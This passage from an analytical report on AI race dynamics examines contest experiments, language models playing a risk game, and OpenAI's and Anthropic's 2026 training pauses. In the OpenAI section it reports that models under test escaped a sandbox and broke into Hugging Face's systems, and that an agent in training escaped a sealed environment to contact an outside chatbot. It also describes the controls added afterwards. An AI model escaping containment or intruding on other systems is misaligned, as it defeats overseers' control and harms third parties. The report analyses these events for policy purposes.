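The rival's behaviour mattered much more. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival chose unsafe development in the previous round. The finding in the experiment's title, that people take more risks when they fall behind, has weaker support. The researchers looked for it only after their planned tests failed, and it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not the other.

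Such a pattern could also have causes other than fear of falling behind. A participant who expects to lose faces no setback, so unsafe steps carry no risk for them and pay more in every round. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a laggard risks a disaster that harms both sides, so its gamble is more serious.

### What a £2 setback can show

The game is in one respect an unusually clean test of self-deterrence, because participants' own choices created all of the danger and the screen showed it growing. A contestant in a shared catastrophe has less reason to hold back, because rivals create part of the risk and suffer part of the harm. If people hardly react to the difference between 60 and 90 percent when the danger is entirely their own, they probably won't react to a shared danger as precisely as the models assume.

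The game can't show how much people would hold back when a catastrophe threatens more than the prize. The setback took only what participants had earned in the race, so L, the value of what they already had, was zero. Their recklessness also harmed nobody else. Someone who accepts an even chance of losing £2 might refuse the same chance of dying, or of killing others.

The game also differs from most models of an AI race, in which a catastrophe harms the loser as well as the winner. Losing the game was the safest outcome, so a participant at the highest risk could do well by staying slightly behind. Against a rival who was always unsafe, a participant who started safe and then copied the rival would earn about 17 on average, compared with 7 for one who was unsafe from the start.

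The experiments by Walker and Gardner and by Smith, Houser and colleagues came closer to modeling a shared disaster, but their participants were sharing or dividing something instead of racing for a single prize. A better test than any of these would have contestants race for a prize that any one of them could destroy for everyone by taking unsafe steps.

### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game, with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the main comparison. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The most careful model, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, chose it 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for Google's Gemini models.

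OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, almost matched the human average, but people and models played differently in ways the averages don't show. The researchers grouped similar sequences of choices and found eleven patterns. People used all eleven, while both Claude models fell almost entirely into two, each of which starts with both players choosing safe development. A simulation that replaced people with copies of one model would therefore miss most of the variety in how people race.

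The models also differed in what best predicted their next choice, according to a statistical analysis by Pham and colleagues. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, the best predictor was the rival's previous choice. For two of the Gemini models, it was the level of risk, so a model can react to danger and still choose unsafe development most of the time. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). The order reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, with 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead.

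These choices may not reflect an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. That model was not one of the seven, so the test doesn't show how well those seven understood the danger they faced. In another check, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the choices depended on which letter stood for which action. Developers who let AI agents make decisions about risk should therefore worry about which model they use and how they word its instructions at least as much as about the incentives in the race.

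### Overspending when nothing can go wrong

People also compete too hard in contests without any danger. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) reviews experiments that use Tullock's simple rule. In the earliest, from 1989, two people competed for $8 and spent an average of $2.24 each, compared with $2 in equilibrium. Later experiments found much larger gaps, with median overspending of 72 percent across 30 of them. In several, the average participant lost money.

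If contestants in this report's example, with a risk of 0.01 per unit of effort, also spent 72 percent more than the equilibrium amount, the probability of catastrophe would be 38 percent instead of 24 percent for a prize of 100, and 82 percent instead of 63 percent for a very large prize. No experiment has tested whether overspending persists when effort endangers the prize, so these figures only indicate how much it could matter.

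Whether self-deterrence can limit overspending depends on why people overspend. Some people enjoy winning. When Sheremeta ran a contest with a prize of zero, more than 40 percent of participants still spent money to compete, and those who spent more also tended to spend more when there was a prize. Enjoyment of winning works like a larger prize, which in the simple contest never pushes total effort above 100 units.

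In another of Sheremeta's experiments, four people competed for a prize of 120, and each should have spent 22.5. They spent 29.3 on average when spending was capped at 60, but 21.0 when it was capped at 40. A cap well above the best choice shouldn't affect someone who calculates correctly, but it limits how much a confused person can overspend. An AI race has no low cap on spending to limit such errors.

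Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2012), in *Overdissipation and convergence in rent-seeking experiments*, found the same excess with British students, who spent 26 on average when the equilibrium was 15. Effort was much closer to the equilibrium when contestants shared the prize in proportion to their effort and each extra unit of effort cost more than the last. Competition between AI companies may therefore be less reckless in a market that several can share than in one that a single company takes over.

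Their participants also spent less as they gained experience, by roughly six to eight units over 30 contests. Developers who learn about danger only from a catastrophe won't have that chance, although smaller accidents can teach them something. Inexperience may not be the only cause of overspending, since the studies that Modak Chowdhury and Marini (2024) revisit in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* found that overspending grows with the number of contestants.

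### OpenAI's pauses

AI developers have more at stake than participants in laboratory experiments, and several slowed down in 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety framework calls critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, gives both developments as background to its decision to slow down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

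OpenAI gave up training time and computing power when it paused. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. The paused training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. New monitoring also used computing power equal to about 20 percent of the computing it monitored. Investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18 percent in a quarter, well behind Anthropic's, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

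Self-deterrence could explain this, since an accident in its own laboratory gives a developer more reason to hold back. But the victim was another company, which could sue or complain to regulators, and customers might not trust a developer that can't contain its own models. A company with no fear of a wider catastrophe could have made the same decision. Some online commentators suggested that "safety" might become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

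OpenAI paused training again in late September after an agent being trained found a way out of a supposedly sealed environment and contacted an outside chatbot. This was the second pause in three months, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI cut its most capable models off from the internet during training and built a system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

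OpenAI had good reason to distrust its earlier precautions. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's own testing agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that connected the training systems to the outside. Both pauses followed a specific failure, and OpenAI added new controls before returning to full speed. This fits Gan's model, in which a delay is worth only as much as the safety work developers do in the meantime, but it also fits the ordinary practice of stopping a production line to repair a fault.

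OpenAI also held back a finished product. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage of development and use. Such a rule resembles a ceiling on risk more than a discount on the prize, because it depends on whether a model meets a standard, not on how much the company would earn. But OpenAI sets the standard itself, so outsiders can't tell whether it would stay the same if the prize grew.

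Withholding a model from customers is weaker evidence of self-deterrence than not training it, because withholding reduces misuse and legal risk but a catastrophe could still begin inside the company. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report based on Axios's interviews with more than two dozen people, says that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic found the next models harder to control in internal tests and thought some might never be released. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Only stopping training would greatly reduce the danger of a model escaping before release, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risk.

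Neither company had announced a general halt. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day before it cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of its restraint. Five days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers can reliably control them.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a reaction to an accident. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He published a second essay on 30 November, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its main announcement. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, and that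 six weeks was a long time in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

He also explained why Anthropic would not stop altogether. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that building it safely is possible, adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In terms of the entry condition, he thinks staying out would leave a large background risk and a bad outcome if rivals won, so he wants to keep competing, but more slowly.

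Even a company that cares only about its own value can justify a short delay without much fear of catastrophe. In Gan's model, with three evenly matched labs and his main estimate of decisiveness, falling six weeks behind lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.1 percent. Since the prize is half of the lab's expected wealth, that wealth falls by about 3.4 percent, or slightly less than 4 percent after allowing for receiving everything later. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the probability of survival by a larger proportion, for example from 50 to 52 percent. This is only an illustration, because Gan chose his measure of decisiveness to fit an assumed race. But it suggests that a six-week delay, taken alone, is consistent with a wide range of motives.

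One motive is to protect the company's lead. Part of the delay went into securing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to develop it. A developer with no concern about catastrophe would still want to prevent that, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic described the delay in those terms in its filing for a stock market listing on 26 October. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

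Restraint can also attract staff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei saying that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals took more interest in those practices when candidates mentioned them. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which leads others to do the same, and that its safety practices are still inadequate.

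The stock market gave no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the essay. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay either. Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or could check when training started. The company had kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November.

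Anthropic's reassignment of staff is further evidence, beyond its schedule, that it gave something up. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also promised not to use a new leading model for capability research for 14 days after training it. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as capability research.

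AI development that is slower than planned can still be very fast. A few weeks before the essay, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated from Anthropic's internal data and interviews that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the speedup to help from AI itself. Similarly, a drastic cut in effort in the simple contest still left a high risk.

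### Restraint that depends on rivals

Another explanation is that the companies hope for joint restraint, and their own proposals support it. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. A few hours after his essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people.

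A developer that delays only briefly on its own but would accept a much longer delay under a common rule is behaving like Gan's labs. Asking for such a rule is therefore evidence that self-deterrence exists and that the developer finds it insufficient. But large companies can also ask for regulation to burden smaller competitors or improve their own reputation, which weakens this evidence.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first slowdown pledge applied only if every rival did the same, while its November delay has no such condition. Of the developers' 2026 decisions described here, the delay is the best candidate for self-deterrence, because Anthropic acted without an incident, a legal requirement or a promise from its rivals. But Amodei publicised the decision while asking for a law that would bind Anthropic's rivals, so the company may have been setting an example.

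### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different behaviour in situations that developers may soon face.

| Explanation | What developers would do |
|---|---|
| Self-deterrence | Slow down training and internal use of dangerous models, even in secret and while rivals continue |
| Liability and regulators | Hold back products that could harm people who can sue, and slow down more where laws are stricter |
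| Customers and recruits | Publicise their restraint and keep selling on schedule |
| Protecting the lead | Wait until the weights are secure, then return to full speed |
| Joint restraint | Slow down while rivals might follow, and speed up again if they don't |

Most of the developers' conduct in 2026 has several possible explanations. OpenAI's pauses affected internal training, as self-deterrence predicts, but they followed incidents that could have brought lawsuits or regulation. Anthropic's delay also affected internal training and followed no incident, but the company decided on it shortly before its stock market listing, and the delay served to protect valuable weights.

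Anthropic's decision in January should help show why it delayed. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Suppose that the weights are secure, Congress has passed nothing and a rival has just released a stronger model, but Anthropic still waits because its models' alignment is not good enough. Fear of what its own model might do would then explain the delay much better than commercial security or joint restraint. If Anthropic resumed as soon as a rival moved ahead, the delay would look more like an attempt to lead by example.

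Outsiders would need to see the reasons for the decision as well as the dates. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could compare a company's estimate of the danger with its choice of speed, and record pauses that it never announced. Outsiders could then tell whether developers slow down when their estimate of the added risk rises, or only when an incident, a lawsuit or a rival gives them another reason.
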